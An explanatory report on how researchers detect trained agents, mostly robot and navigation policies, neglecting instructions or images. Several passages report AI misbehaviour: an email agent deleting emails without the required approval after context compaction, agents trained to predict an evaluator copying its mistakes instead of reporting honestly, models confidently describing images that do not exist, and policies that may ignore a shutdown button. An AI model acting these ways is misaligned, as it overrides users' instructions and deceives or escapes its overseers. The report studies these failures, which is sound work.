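# Detecting When a Trained Agent Disregards Inputs It Was Meant to Use

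## What it means for an agent to disregard an input

A trained agent is a computer program that has learned, from examples or by trial and error, how to act on its inputs, such as camera images, a written instruction, a file of measurements or the results of its own earlier steps. Its designers expect it to rely on these inputs, but training usually checks only what the agent does, and an agent can do the right thing while ignoring an input they considered essential. Researchers have found such cases in robots, game-playing programs and assistants built on language models.

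A simulated robot arm had learned to carry out the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced that instruction with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" and "xxx". The arm still took hold of the salad dressing and tried to put it in the basket, with almost the same movements as before. When the researchers kept the original instruction but removed the bottle, the arm moved to where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper, even though there was nothing to grasp.

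This robot's behaviour does not prove that it ignores language, though it may. The gibberish gave it no other task, and the familiar scene may have been enough to trigger the familiar movement. Several different faults could produce the same behaviour, and so could one condition that is not a fault.

### Policies, channels, goals and proxies

A policy is the learned rule that maps what an agent receives to what it does. The robot arm runs on a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which takes images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) writes such a policy as *a* = π(*o*, *ℓ*; *ξ*), where *a* is the action, *o* the observation, *ℓ* the instruction and *ξ* a random seed. The policy takes *ℓ* as an argument, but the action need not vary with *ℓ*, just as the function *f*(*x*, *y*) = 3*x* + 0*y* does not vary with *y*.

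An input channel is one separable source of information given to a policy, such as a camera, an instruction or a data file. A policy neglects a channel when the input is present but the policy's behaviour does not depend on it in the way the designers intended. The definition must include the designers' intention because a policy can be right to ignore some information, as when a robot ignores the wallpaper in a room.

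The goal specification is whatever the designers use to state what they want. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, this is the reward function, and the agent may never receive it as an input. For a robot that takes orders, it is mostly the instruction the robot receives with each task. Even a correct specification does not determine what the agent learns. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two learned functions can both do well in training and still differ on new inputs.

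Which inputs count as new depends on the training distribution, meaning the range of situations used in training and how often each came up. Within that range, some features or goals match the intended goal so closely that an agent can use them in its place. These are called proxies. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes proxies as correlating with the intended objective in training but not elsewhere. In its best-known example, the video game CoinRun, "go right" was a proxy for "get the coin". For the robot arm, the layout of the table could be a proxy for the instruction. LIBERO, the widely used simulated benchmark on which Zhou and colleagues built their tests, encourages this because its test tasks repeat the training tasks with the same instructions and objects and only slightly shifted starting positions.

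### Four situations that look alike from outside

If an agent behaves the same after an input is changed, the input may have been redundant, in which case ignoring it does not worsen the agent's results. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) formalizes this idea. An agent has an incentive to observe something if access to it raises the best result the agent could obtain. Some observations, which the paper calls "nonrequisite", cannot raise that result whatever their values, and an optimal decision need not depend on them.

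An input can also be redundant for only part of a task. At the start, a robot arm could do many things, and it needs the instruction to choose. Once it is moving towards, say, the soup, its motion shows which task it is doing. *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that from that point on, a policy that uses the instruction and one that ignores it score exactly the same on the training data.

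A different possibility is that the input never reached the decision. Language-model agents are prone to this in long sessions, because the scaffold (the software that supplies the model with tools, memory and prompts) replaces the conversation with a summary when it grows too long. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that was asked to suggest emails for deletion and told "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before the summary, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule and 28 of the 75 where the summary left it out. The model can't fairly be said to have disregarded a rule it no longer had, but the user had given the rule to the whole agent, including the scaffold, and the whole agent broke it. The lost rule doesn't explain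 all the deletions, because when the researchers repeated it right after the summary, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions.

An input can also leave a trace inside the network without visibly affecting what the agent does. Researchers look for such traces with a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether information can be read from a network's internal activity. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found that probes could identify the kind of prompt a robot policy had received, such as a normal or negated instruction, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5, a much-studied VLA policy, *not* to do a task, it completed the task in 96.7% of 30 episodes, compared with 86.7% under the ordinary instruction. The negation plainly did not stop the robot, although 30 episodes are few and the success rate could miss small changes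 in how the arm moved.

Finally, an input can affect an agent's action but be outweighed by another cue. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the requested object to a new place, and π0.5 still reached for the old place most of the time. The instruction can influence the action by two routes within the network. One runs through the image and helps locate the named object where it is now. The other runs directly from the instruction to the action and pulls the arm towards where the object was in training. The researchers blocked each route in turn over 200 episodes. The arm reached the moved object 29 times with both routes open, 0 times with the image route blocked, and 64 times with the direct route blocked.

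That pair of numbers is informative because the rival explanation predicts something else. Had the policy made no use of the object's current position, blocking the route that carries it would have changed nothing. In the original scenes, by contrast, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked, since both routes led to the same place. Only moving the object set them against each other. (Even then 64 of 200 is a minority, so the competing cue is probably not the whole story.)

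An engineer would respond differently to each of these cases. A better summariser would help the email agent but not the robot arm, and a redundant input may need no repair until circumstances change.

### Sensitivity, adherence and three kinds of edit

An agent's behaviour is sensitive to an input if changing the input changes the behaviour. It adheres to the input if it changes in the way the input specifies. People easily mistake sensitivity for adherence, because a drop in performance after someone tampers with an instruction looks like proof that the agent was following it.

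In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured both whether policies were sensitive to the instruction and whether they followed it. On LIBERO's Object tasks, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success rate from 98.2% to 64.9%, so the policy was sensitive to language. But when the instruction named a different object that was visible and within reach, the arm went for that object in only 13.0% of trials and for the old one in 86.5%.

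In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) put the words "if no task is given do not move" in front of instructions that did give a task. The added words should have made no difference, but the success rate of one small policy, SmolVLA, fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. When SmolVLA was given the same words and no task, it should have stayed still, but it moved in every episode.

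To distinguish adherence from mere sensitivity, testers need to know in advance how the agent should respond to a change. Three kinds of edit cover most cases. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) defines them for agents that analyse data and calls them null intervention, withdrawal and flip. They carry over to robots fairly easily. This report uses "swap" instead of "flip".

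| Edit | Robot with an instruction | Agent with a data file | What an agent that uses the input should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null edit: the form changes, the correct behaviour does not | Reword the order | Shuffle the rows | Act as before, apart from ordinary variation between runs |
| Withdrawal: the needed information disappears | Blank the order | Delete the relevant measurements | Hold still, ask, or report that something is missing |
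| Swap: another valid input calls for different behaviour | Name another object in the same scene | Alter the data so that they support another answer | Do the new thing, or give the new answer |

The null edit is a control. If an agent's answers shift as much after a harmless change as after a swap, the swap doesn't show whether the agent follows the input. Answers also vary between runs of an unchanged task, so researchers have to measure that variation too. In Zhang and Li's main set of tasks, the Claude models' answers agreed 98% of the time, both across a null edit and between two runs of the same task.

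The effects of withdrawing an input can be hard to interpret. Zhang and Li asked an agent which gene marks a certain type of cell after deleting that gene from the data. The agent remarked that the gene was missing, then chose it anyway as "the only option left". They call this noticing without acting. But elimination is a reasonable way to answer a multiple-choice question, and the format pushed the agent to pick something. Similarly, Jang and colleagues hold that a robot given an empty instruction should not start. That seems right, but they also point out that ordinary training pairs every input with a demonstrated action and contains no example of holding still.

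A swap avoids much of this because the testers know which one response is correct. The gibberish in the salad-dressing case was a withdrawal. It showed that the arm could produce the familiar movement without a meaningful sentence, but not whether a valid order for something else would have redirected it.

### Two scenes and two instructions

Suppose a robot works at two tables, one red and one blue, each with a cup and a bowl within reach. In training, the instruction was always "pick up the cup" at the red table and "pick up the bowl" at the blue table. The resulting policy might follow the instruction, or it might use only the colour of the table.

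| Table | Instruction | Occurred in training? | Instruction-following policy | Scene-following policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Cup | Yes | Cup | Cup |
| Blue | Bowl | Yes | Bowl | Bowl |
| Red | Bowl | No | Bowl | Cup |
| Blue | Cup | No | Cup | Bowl |

Both policies score 100% on the two familiar combinations, so no number of further trials on those combinations would distinguish them. On the two unfamiliar combinations, the instruction-following policy still scores 100%, but the scene-following policy scores 0%. The scene-following policy would score 50% on a test that mixed all four combinations equally, and evaluators could mistake its failures for clumsiness if they didn't check which object it had picked up.

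Both unfamiliar combinations are worth testing, because a policy that reached for the bowl whenever the table and instruction conflicted would pass at the red table and fail at the blue one. Zhang and Li prove more generally that no evaluator that sees only runs on the original input can determine whether the agent's answer follows that input.

Real policies come close to the extremes in the table. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave robot policies the instruction for a different task. One architecture completed the new task in 97% of trials when only the instruction identified the task, but in 0% when the layout identified it. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene completed the new task in 98% and 0% of trials respectively, so it had learned to follow instructions but did so only where training had made that necessary. However, π0.5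 still followed the new instruction in 28% of episodes where the layout identified the task. It completed neither task in another 42%, a result that fits neither column of the table.

### Why neglect matters when scores are high

Whether an agent uses its instructions matters even if it does the right thing in every familiar situation, because people need an instruction most when it differs from what the agent would have done anyway. Corrections, changes of mind and orders to stop are all of this kind, and they may be rare or absent in the training data and in the tests on which the agent scores well.

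Li and colleagues told π0.5 to put the alphabet soup in the basket, then, while the arm was reaching, told it to fetch the salad dressing instead. The arm complied in 7 of 10 trials when the new instruction came at step 8 of the movement. When it came at step 16, with both objects still in view, the arm complied in only 1 of 10 trials and still delivered the soup in 7. Stopping may be no easier than redirecting. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes halting prohibited behaviour already under way as a remaining challenge, and adds that a robot that stops may drop what it is holding.

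An agent can also fail to use evidence that something has gone wrong. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though its observations included the penalties it was receiving.

Robot policies can still use language to choose between tasks. In a kitchen scene where ten different tasks were possible, Jang and colleagues gave two versions of Nvidia's GR00T policy the instruction for another of those tasks, and the robot completed it in 92% and 96% of episodes. But the same two versions also started moving in every episode when the instruction was impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese", and in 61% and 73% of those episodes they completed a task that nobody had requested. A designer who relied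 on the first pair of figures might add a safeguard that holds the arm still whenever the instruction is blank, but this would not prevent these failures because an impossible instruction is not blank.

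## Why training can leave an input unused, and what would prove it

In the example of the red and blue tables, the colour always matched the instruction, so a policy could ignore either one and still fit all the training data. Real training data usually contain some exceptions, which favour policies that use the instruction. Researchers can calculate how strong this effect is.

### How much an instruction can add to an image

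Suppose that at the red table the instruction was "pick up the cup" in 95% of the training examples and "pick up the bowl" in the other 5%, with the proportions reversed at the blue table. Someone who sees the red table can guess the instruction without being sure of it. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For outcomes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. With *ℓ* for the instruction and *o* for the image, that gives

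*H*(*ℓ* | *o*) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits.

Conditional mutual information measures how much the instruction and the action *a* reveal about each other once the image is known. It is the uncertainty about the instruction given the image, minus whatever uncertainty remains after seeing the action as well:

*I*(*ℓ*; *a* | *o*) = *H*(*ℓ* | *o*) − *H*(*ℓ* | *o*, *a*) ≤ *H*(*ℓ* | *o*).

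The inequality holds because the remaining uncertainty cannot be negative. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to explain why robot policies neglect language. It argues that people usually collect robot data by repeating one task in one scene, so the image almost determines the instruction. *H*(*ℓ* | *o*) is then close to zero, so the information shared by instruction and action must be too, which the paper calls information collapse. In the example, the shared information is at most 0.29 bits.

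Bayes' rule shows where those 0.29 bits come from. Lian and colleagues write the ideal policy as a guess based on the image alone, *p*(*a* | *o*), multiplied by a correction for the instruction, *p*(*ℓ* | *a*, *o*) / *p*(*ℓ* | *o*). When the instruction at the red table is "cup", the guess gives the cup a probability of 0.95, and the correction multiplies it by only 1.05. In the one example out of 20 where the instruction is "bowl", the correction has to multiply the bowl's probability by 20.

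A policy that always picks the usual object for the colour of the table is right on 95% of the training data. Training usually reduces a loss, which penalises the policy for giving the demonstrated action a low probability. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that if *H*(*ℓ* | *o*) is at most ε, the best policy without language has a loss at most ε higher than the best policy with it. In the example, the best loss is 0 bits with the instruction and 0.29 bits without it.

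The average difference is even smaller over a whole demonstration, which contains many images but only one instruction. If only the first 10 of every 100 images left the task unclear, the average benefit of reading the instruction would fall to 0.029 bits per image. *ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested how soon the images reveal the task. A probe trained on a policy's internal representation of the camera images, without the instruction, identified which of ten LIBERO Object tasks was under way with 95.8% accuracy. The paper also compared two runs that started in the same scene with different instructions. A probe could tell these runs apart only after the robot had grasped something.

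Lian and colleagues go too far when they write that the bound prevents a model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image already supplies. The bound describes the images, instructions and actions that occur together in the training data. If colour and instruction always matched, every policy would have zero conditional mutual information on those data, even one that followed instructions perfectly. The instruction-following policy would still pick up the bowl at the red table when someone asked for it. The bound therefore shows that training does little to encourage use of the instruction, but not that the resulting policy ignores it. Their finding that models trained without any instructions do almost as well on three of the four LIBERO suites does not show this either, since a model that receives instructions may have learned something different.

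### Conditional mutual information as a detector

To find out what a particular policy does, a tester has to give it instructions that don't normally go with the scene. Chen and colleagues do this one moment at a time. They take a state *s*, meaning the positions of the robot and the objects at that moment, and give the policy each instruction in turn. Then they calculate

*I*(*A*; *L* | *S* = *s*) = *H*(*A* | *S* = *s*) − *H*(*A* | *S* = *s*, *L*).

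The first term measures how much the actions vary across all instructions, and the second measures how much they vary when the instruction stays the same. The policies are partly random, so the researchers draw 32 short sequences of actions for each instruction. They turn these samples into a smooth probability curve by placing a small bell curve on each one, a method called kernel density estimation. They do the same for the samples from all instructions together, then subtract the entropy for a fixed instruction from the entropy across all instructions. To keep the estimate stable, they represent each sequence only by the difference between its last action and the robot's current state. The robot never has to finish a task, so the method takes much less work than a full swap test.

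At the red table, with each instruction given equally often, four simple policies would have these values:

| Policy | Told "cup" | Told "bowl" | Conditional mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | Cup | Bowl | 1 bit |
| Follows the table's colour | Cup | Cup | 0 bits |
| Chooses at random | Either | Either | 0 bits |
| Reverses the instruction | Bowl | Cup | 1 bit |

Chen and colleagues also divide the measure by *H*(*A* | *S* = *s*) to estimate what share of the variation in the actions comes from the instruction. This helps when policies differ in how erratic they are. But the ratio isn't a true percentage for continuous movements, because their entropy depends on the units and can be negative.

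Conditional mutual information near zero signals neglect because a robot that is about to do two different tasks should usually move in two different ways. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for a pair of instructions. They assume that switching tasks requires the two action distributions to differ by at least ε, measured as the share of probability that must move to turn one into the other. The conditional mutual information must then be at least ε²/2 in natural units, so a state with a lower value cannot support the switch. If half the probability has to move, for example, the minimum is 0.125 natural units, or about 0.18 bits.

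A low value is a warning only where the instructions call for different next movements. "Put the bowl on the plate" and "put the bowl on the stove" both begin with reaching for the bowl, so a policy that follows instructions perfectly could have a value of zero at the start. Chen and colleagues note that robots switch between these two tasks easily because the movements overlap.

A high value on this measure doesn't prove that a policy behaves correctly. The fourth policy in the table responds to the instruction without following it, yet it scores as well as the policy that obeys. Chen and colleagues describe less tidy cases, in which different instructions can push a policy towards different wrong movements, or an instruction can make it choose a single wrong movement with high confidence. They also compared the measure with how often policies completed a new task after the instruction changed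 partway through. The correlation was 0.74 across several models, which leaves about 45% of the variation unexplained, and above 0.9 among versions of π0.5.

A policy can also depend strongly on language without representing where objects are. Zhang and colleagues call this possibility instruction-conditioned retrieval, in which the instruction selects a familiar path or location and vision only adjusts the movement. In familiar scenes, such a policy would have a high value and usually succeed, but it could fail once someone moved the object, as π0.5 usually did.

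LangForce offers a partial test of this concern because its training explicitly rewards actions that carry information about the instruction. *APT* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) compared it with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO. When the instruction named a different object in the Spatial scenes, LangForce succeeded in 48% of trials and π0.5 in 1%. But when the objects in the Goal scenes changed places and the instruction stayed the same, LangForce succeeded in 4% and π0.5 in 38%. The researchers suggest that LangForce relied too heavily on language and did not adapt to the new layout. The two models also differ in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

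### Inputs that an optimal policy needs

Conditional mutual information can help show whether a policy uses an instruction, but not whether the task requires it. Causal influence diagrams address whether the task requires it. These diagrams show facts about the world, the agent's decision and its utility (the score it should maximise). Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into the decision comes from something the agent can observe before deciding.

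*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as responding to a variable if changing that variable would change the decision in at least one circumstance. A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it, so there is no response incentive if even one optimal policy ignores it.

This is stricter than asking whether the information would be useful. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken. The pilot would benefit from knowing the altitude but cannot respond to it. They also describe a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The number of graduate students in the class is known and relevant, so the lecturer has a reason to respond to it. The lecturer does not know which students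 will fall ill, although that is relevant, and the known reviews of the lecturer's latest paper have no bearing on the decision.

Everitt and colleagues prove that one can check for possible response incentives from the diagram alone, in two steps:

1. For each observation, ask whether it could reveal anything about the utility to someone who already knew the decision and all the other observations. If it couldn't, delete its arrow into the decision.
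2. Look for a chain of arrows from the variable to the decision. If there is one, a response incentive is possible. If there is none, it is impossible.

A diagram for the robot at the two tables, with some wallpaper added, has these arrows:

- wanted object → instruction → robot's choice
- wanted object → table colour → robot's choice
- wallpaper → robot's choice
- wanted object → score
- robot's choice → score

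The wallpaper has no connection with the wanted object, so it reveals nothing about the score and its arrow is removed. The arrows from the instruction and the table's colour stay, because each might reveal more about the wanted object to someone who already knows the other. Chains of arrows lead from the instruction, the colour and the wanted object to the robot's choice, so response incentives are possible for all three.

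Whether an input has a response incentive depends on the probabilities. If the instruction always names the wanted object and the colour always matches it, neither input has a response incentive, because an optimal policy can use either one and ignore the other. The wanted object itself does have a response incentive, because every optimal policy must find out which object is wanted.

If the colour matches only 95% of the time, a policy that uses only the colour is right 95% of the time, while one that follows the instruction is always right. Only the instruction now has a response incentive. A policy that ignores it is missing information it needs, and training has failed to make the policy use it. When the colour always matches, a policy that ignores the instruction has learned a perfectly good solution to the problem it was given.

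The diagram doesn't measure how much an input matters, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. If the colour matched 99.99% of the time, the instruction would still have a response incentive, even though ignoring it would cause only one mistake in 10,000 trials. The information bound captures this difference because the uncertainty about the instruction would fall from 0.29 bits to about 0.0015.

The result also depends on which situations the diagram covers. If someone repaints the tables after training, the colour stops being a reliable guide and the instruction becomes essential, even if it was redundant before. Designers therefore need one diagram for training and another for deployment. Everitt and colleagues mention the shutdown button as an input that an AI system should have an incentive to respond to. If nobody presses the button in training, a system that would ignore it gets the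 same score as one that would obey it.

The method also requires designers to know what causes what. It covers only a single decision, although designers can treat the choice of an entire policy as one decision. It describes optimal policies, but a trained network may not have learned one, so it can ignore an input it needs or respond to one it doesn't.

### Why one run cannot prove that an agent used its data

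Even if designers know that an agent needs an input, they may not be able to tell from its work whether it used that input. Zhang and Li prove that runs on the original input cannot settle this, because for any record of what an agent did with its data and any answer it gave, there are two possible agents that would produce exactly that record and answer but would respond differently if someone changed the data.

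Suppose two agents receive a file and must say which cell type has the highest average activity of a certain gene. Both calculate the averages and correctly answer "type A". Someone then changes the file so that type B has the highest average. The first agent answers "type B", but the second still answers "type A". An evaluator who has only the original records, the answers and the answer key has the same information about both agents, so must give them the same score. The agents' explanations don't help, because they are part of those identical records.

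This shows that a single run can't provide certainty, but it doesn't make the two agents equally likely. If an agent calculates an unexpected number to six decimal places and reports it accurately, it probably used the data, since it could hardly have guessed or remembered the number. Reporting a familiar fact, such as which gene marks a well-known type of cell, is much weaker evidence. The proof also covers only evaluators who judge by what the agent did. Someone who can examine the agent's program or network has more evidence.

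The same construction works against any limited set of tests. Two agents could agree on the original file and on one altered file, then disagree on the next. A successful swap test proves that the answer followed that one change. To conclude that it would follow other changes, testers have to assume that the agent responds to them similarly, which is more reasonable after testing a variety of changes like those the agent will meet in use.

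### When training fits more than one goal

A similar problem arises for an agent's goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if, in every situation used for training, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. The goals diverge substantially if, in some other situation, every policy that is optimal for one does very badly on the other.

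They then prove that training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal outside the training situations if two conditions hold: training could produce any agent that performs optimally in those situations, and the situations are ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges substantially from it. One of their examples is an agent trained to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer that are all accurate. The agent could learn to say whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Both score perfectly in training, but they can give different answers when code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. An agent that had learned to predict the engineer would disregard evidence of the bug even if it could detect it.

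The risk exists even with perfect labels, and mistakes in the labels can make it worse. Friedl and colleagues consider an evaluator who makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Under some further assumptions about the environment, they prove that every optimal agent will reproduce the evaluator's judgements instead of reporting honestly, because copying the mistakes earns a higher score.

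The theorem about ambiguous goals applies only when the optimal policies match exactly. At the two tables, "pick up what the user asked for" and "pick up what goes with this colour" are ambiguous goals if the colour always matches the instruction, but not if it matches 95% of the time, because following the colour is then no longer optimal. An agent may still learn to follow the colour in that case because reading the instruction brings little extra benefit, which the information bound explains better than the theorem does.

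The theorem also assumes that training doesn't favor any of the agents that do equally well, but real training does. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several VLA policies on the same two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. They then swapped the angles and counted how often each policy attempted the task that went with the angle instead of the one in the instruction. SmolVLA never did, even with the largest difference between the angles, and it completed some of the instructed tasks. When the researchers replaced its vision-language model with PaliGemma, the new policy was highly prone to following the camera angle. Replacing it with Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best average score of the vision-language models on general benchmarks, also produced a policy that often followed the angle. The data made it possible for every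 policy to neglect the instruction, but the choice of vision-language model affected whether it did.

The starting point of training also matters. In many VLA policies, the part that produces movements starts with random settings, and Xu and colleagues argue in *APT* that this encourages it to learn from images alone. They first trained that part to produce movements from images, without instructions, and only then added language, so that the robot would not have to learn basic movement and language at the same time. In a simulated test of picking up and placing unfamiliar objects, the same design succeeded in 84% of trials with this extra stage and 56% without it. When the surroundings were also unfamiliar, the figures were 58% and 34%.

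## Removing an input and measuring what is lost

A direct way to test whether an agent needs an input is to remove it and measure how much worse the agent does. Researchers either train a second model that never receives the input or blank the input of a trained model, for example by feeding it black images. Both methods produce a blind baseline, a model that has to work without the input.

### Retraining and blanking

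Retraining without the input shows whether a model can learn the task without it, while blanking the input shows whether one finished model depends on it. Using either result to answer the other question can be misleading.

If the colour of the table always matches the instruction, as in the simplest version of the red and blue tables, a second policy trained without instructions would learn to go by the colour and score 100%. The task therefore doesn't require the instruction, but the original policy might still follow it and fail completely when it is blank. If colour and instruction are unrelated, no policy could do the task well without the instruction. But blanking it would not change the behaviour of a badly trained policy that always reaches for the cup.

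Wallin, Wiberg and Servin (2024), in *Multi-log grasping using reinforcement learning and virtual visual servoing*, tried both approaches on a simulated forestry crane that learned to pick up logs with the help of a depth camera and a greyscale camera. The two approaches gave opposite answers about which camera mattered more. When agents were trained for 20 million steps, those with all inputs passed 91 lessons on average, counting repeats of the final one. Those without the greyscale camera passed 47, and those without the depth camera passed 10. But when the researchers added noise to the inputs of the finished agent, noise in the greyscale image did more damage. They suggest that the depth camera may matter more for learning the task, even if the agent later relies more on the greyscale one.

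These averages come from five runs each and vary widely. The researchers had also tuned the training for the full set of inputs, which put the other agents at a disadvantage. When they replaced both cameras with the angle of the target log, agents passed only about two lessons, although earlier work had taught a crane to pick up a single log from its known position. If a model succeeds without an input, the task can be done without it. Failure is weaker evidence that the input is needed, because the model may have had the wrong training.

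### Navigation agents that did as well without images

In the Room-to-Room navigation benchmark, an agent receives written directions and moves through photographs of real buildings. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) retrained an agent with the images replaced by zeros. In unfamiliar buildings, it reached its goal 22.1% of the time, more often than the full agent, which succeeded 19.6% of the time. An agent given only its previous move and the available moves succeeded 17.1% of the time.

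Whether vision looked useful depended on how the agents were trained, even with the same data and design. It looked useless when training always moved the agent along the correct route, whatever the agent had predicted. When the agents instead followed their own choices in training and received corrections along the way, the full agent succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 13.9% for the one without images.

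*Are You Looking?* (Hu, Fried and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern in two stronger systems. In unfamiliar buildings, one succeeded 29.0% of the time with images and 35.2% without them, while the other succeeded 40.5% of the time with images and 39.7% without. The researchers point out that the simulator allowed only a few moves at each spot. An agent told to turn left at the couch doesn't need to see the couch if there is only one left turn.

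But these agents had made some use of their images. In the buildings used for training, the second system succeeded 62.8% of the time with images and 36.1% without, so it had learned something from them that didn't carry over to new places. Sighted and blind agents also succeeded in different cases, even though their averages were similar. When the researchers combined a sighted agent with a blind one, the pair succeeded 46.9% of the time in unfamiliar buildings, more than two sighted agents (43.5%) or two blind ones (41.0%).

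In *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) then removed the simulator's hints by letting agents move freely, 25 centimetres or 15 degrees at a time. Their full model reached the goal in 20% of trials in unfamiliar buildings. A model without colour images reached it in 17%, and so did a model without the instruction. The agent still needed vision, since the model without colour images had a depth camera, and the success rate was 0% when both were removed.

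The result of removing the instruction is harder to interpret. Only the instruction identified the goal, yet including it added just three percentage points. The full model was probably too weak to make much use of it, since a better design with additional training reached 32%. A small difference between a full model and one without a given input can mean that the input adds little or that the full model has not learned to use it.

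### Robot policies trained without instructions

Lian and colleagues applied the same test to language in robotics. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark, a policy trained without any instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. On LIBERO, the difference depended on the suite:

| LIBERO suite | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
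|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the Goal suite, the same arrangement of objects goes with several tasks, so the image doesn't reveal which one the user wants. The 9.8% score is about what a policy would get by choosing one of the suite's ten tasks at random. In the other suites, the image reveals the task, so the instruction adds little, as expected from the information bound. The ordinary policy must use language to score 97.4% on Goal, but it could have reached its Object score without it.

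Lian and colleagues also trained policies on large collections of real robot data. The loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them, which they call comparable, although 0.13 is over 60% higher. In a simulator that looked different from the training data, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while an ordinary policy of the same general design succeeded 55.2% of the time. The failing policy had never received an instruction, so its failure suggests only that instructions were useful in the new scenes. Lian and colleagues nevertheless present it as the key evidence that robot policies take a visual shortcut.

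### Leading language models without images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from visual question-answering tests and gave only the text to leading models of late 2025. They define a model's mirage score on a benchmark as

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

A model that answers 40% of the questions correctly without images and 80% with them has a mirage score of 0.5. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.7 to 0.8 across six benchmarks. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 0.6 to 0.99, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

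These numbers need some care because the score doesn't correct for lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 80% of the time with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 0.63, even if it relies entirely on the images. One of the medical benchmarks consists of such questions. The paper's later counts also don't quite fit its claim that every model got more from the text alone than it gained from the images, on every benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 335 of 1,042 questions about microscope images (32%) without seeing the images and 68.8% with them, so the images added 37 points.

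The models also rarely mentioned that anything was missing. On 200 questions about images that did not exist, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. For most models, adding instructions common in benchmark tests raised this to between 90% and 100%. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks the researchers tried when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they did not. Asadi and colleagues think a model picks up extra patterns in the questions when it behaves as if it had an image, though they acknowledge they have not identified the mechanism. Whatever the cause, a tester who asks a model to guess may underestimate how well it can do without the image.

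In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) compared ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames, and found that images raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the domain.

A model with a high mirage score may still use the image when it has one. Similarly, a person who knows that bananas are usually yellow can answer a question about a banana's color while blindfolded, but may still look at the picture when it is visible. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that an answer alone does not show whether a model used the image, so it compares answers given with and without the image.

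Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. Only 240 of the 1,042 microscope questions remained. On these, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 15.4%, down from 61.5% on the full set and below the 20% expected from random choice among five options. The model may often have kept the wrong answer it would have given without the image, or the remaining questions may be unusually hard. The filter also discards many sound questions, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions.

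### Training a blind model on the test itself

Testing a finished model without images measures only how well that model can already answer from the text alone, and another model might learn to do better. To test this possibility, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

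This approach needs separate training questions, which many benchmarks lack. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the test questions themselves. The researchers divide the questions into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until they have scored every part, so the model is never scored on questions it was trained on. They also score the same model before this training, and the difference shows how much of the benchmark a model can solve by learning patterns in its questions and answers.

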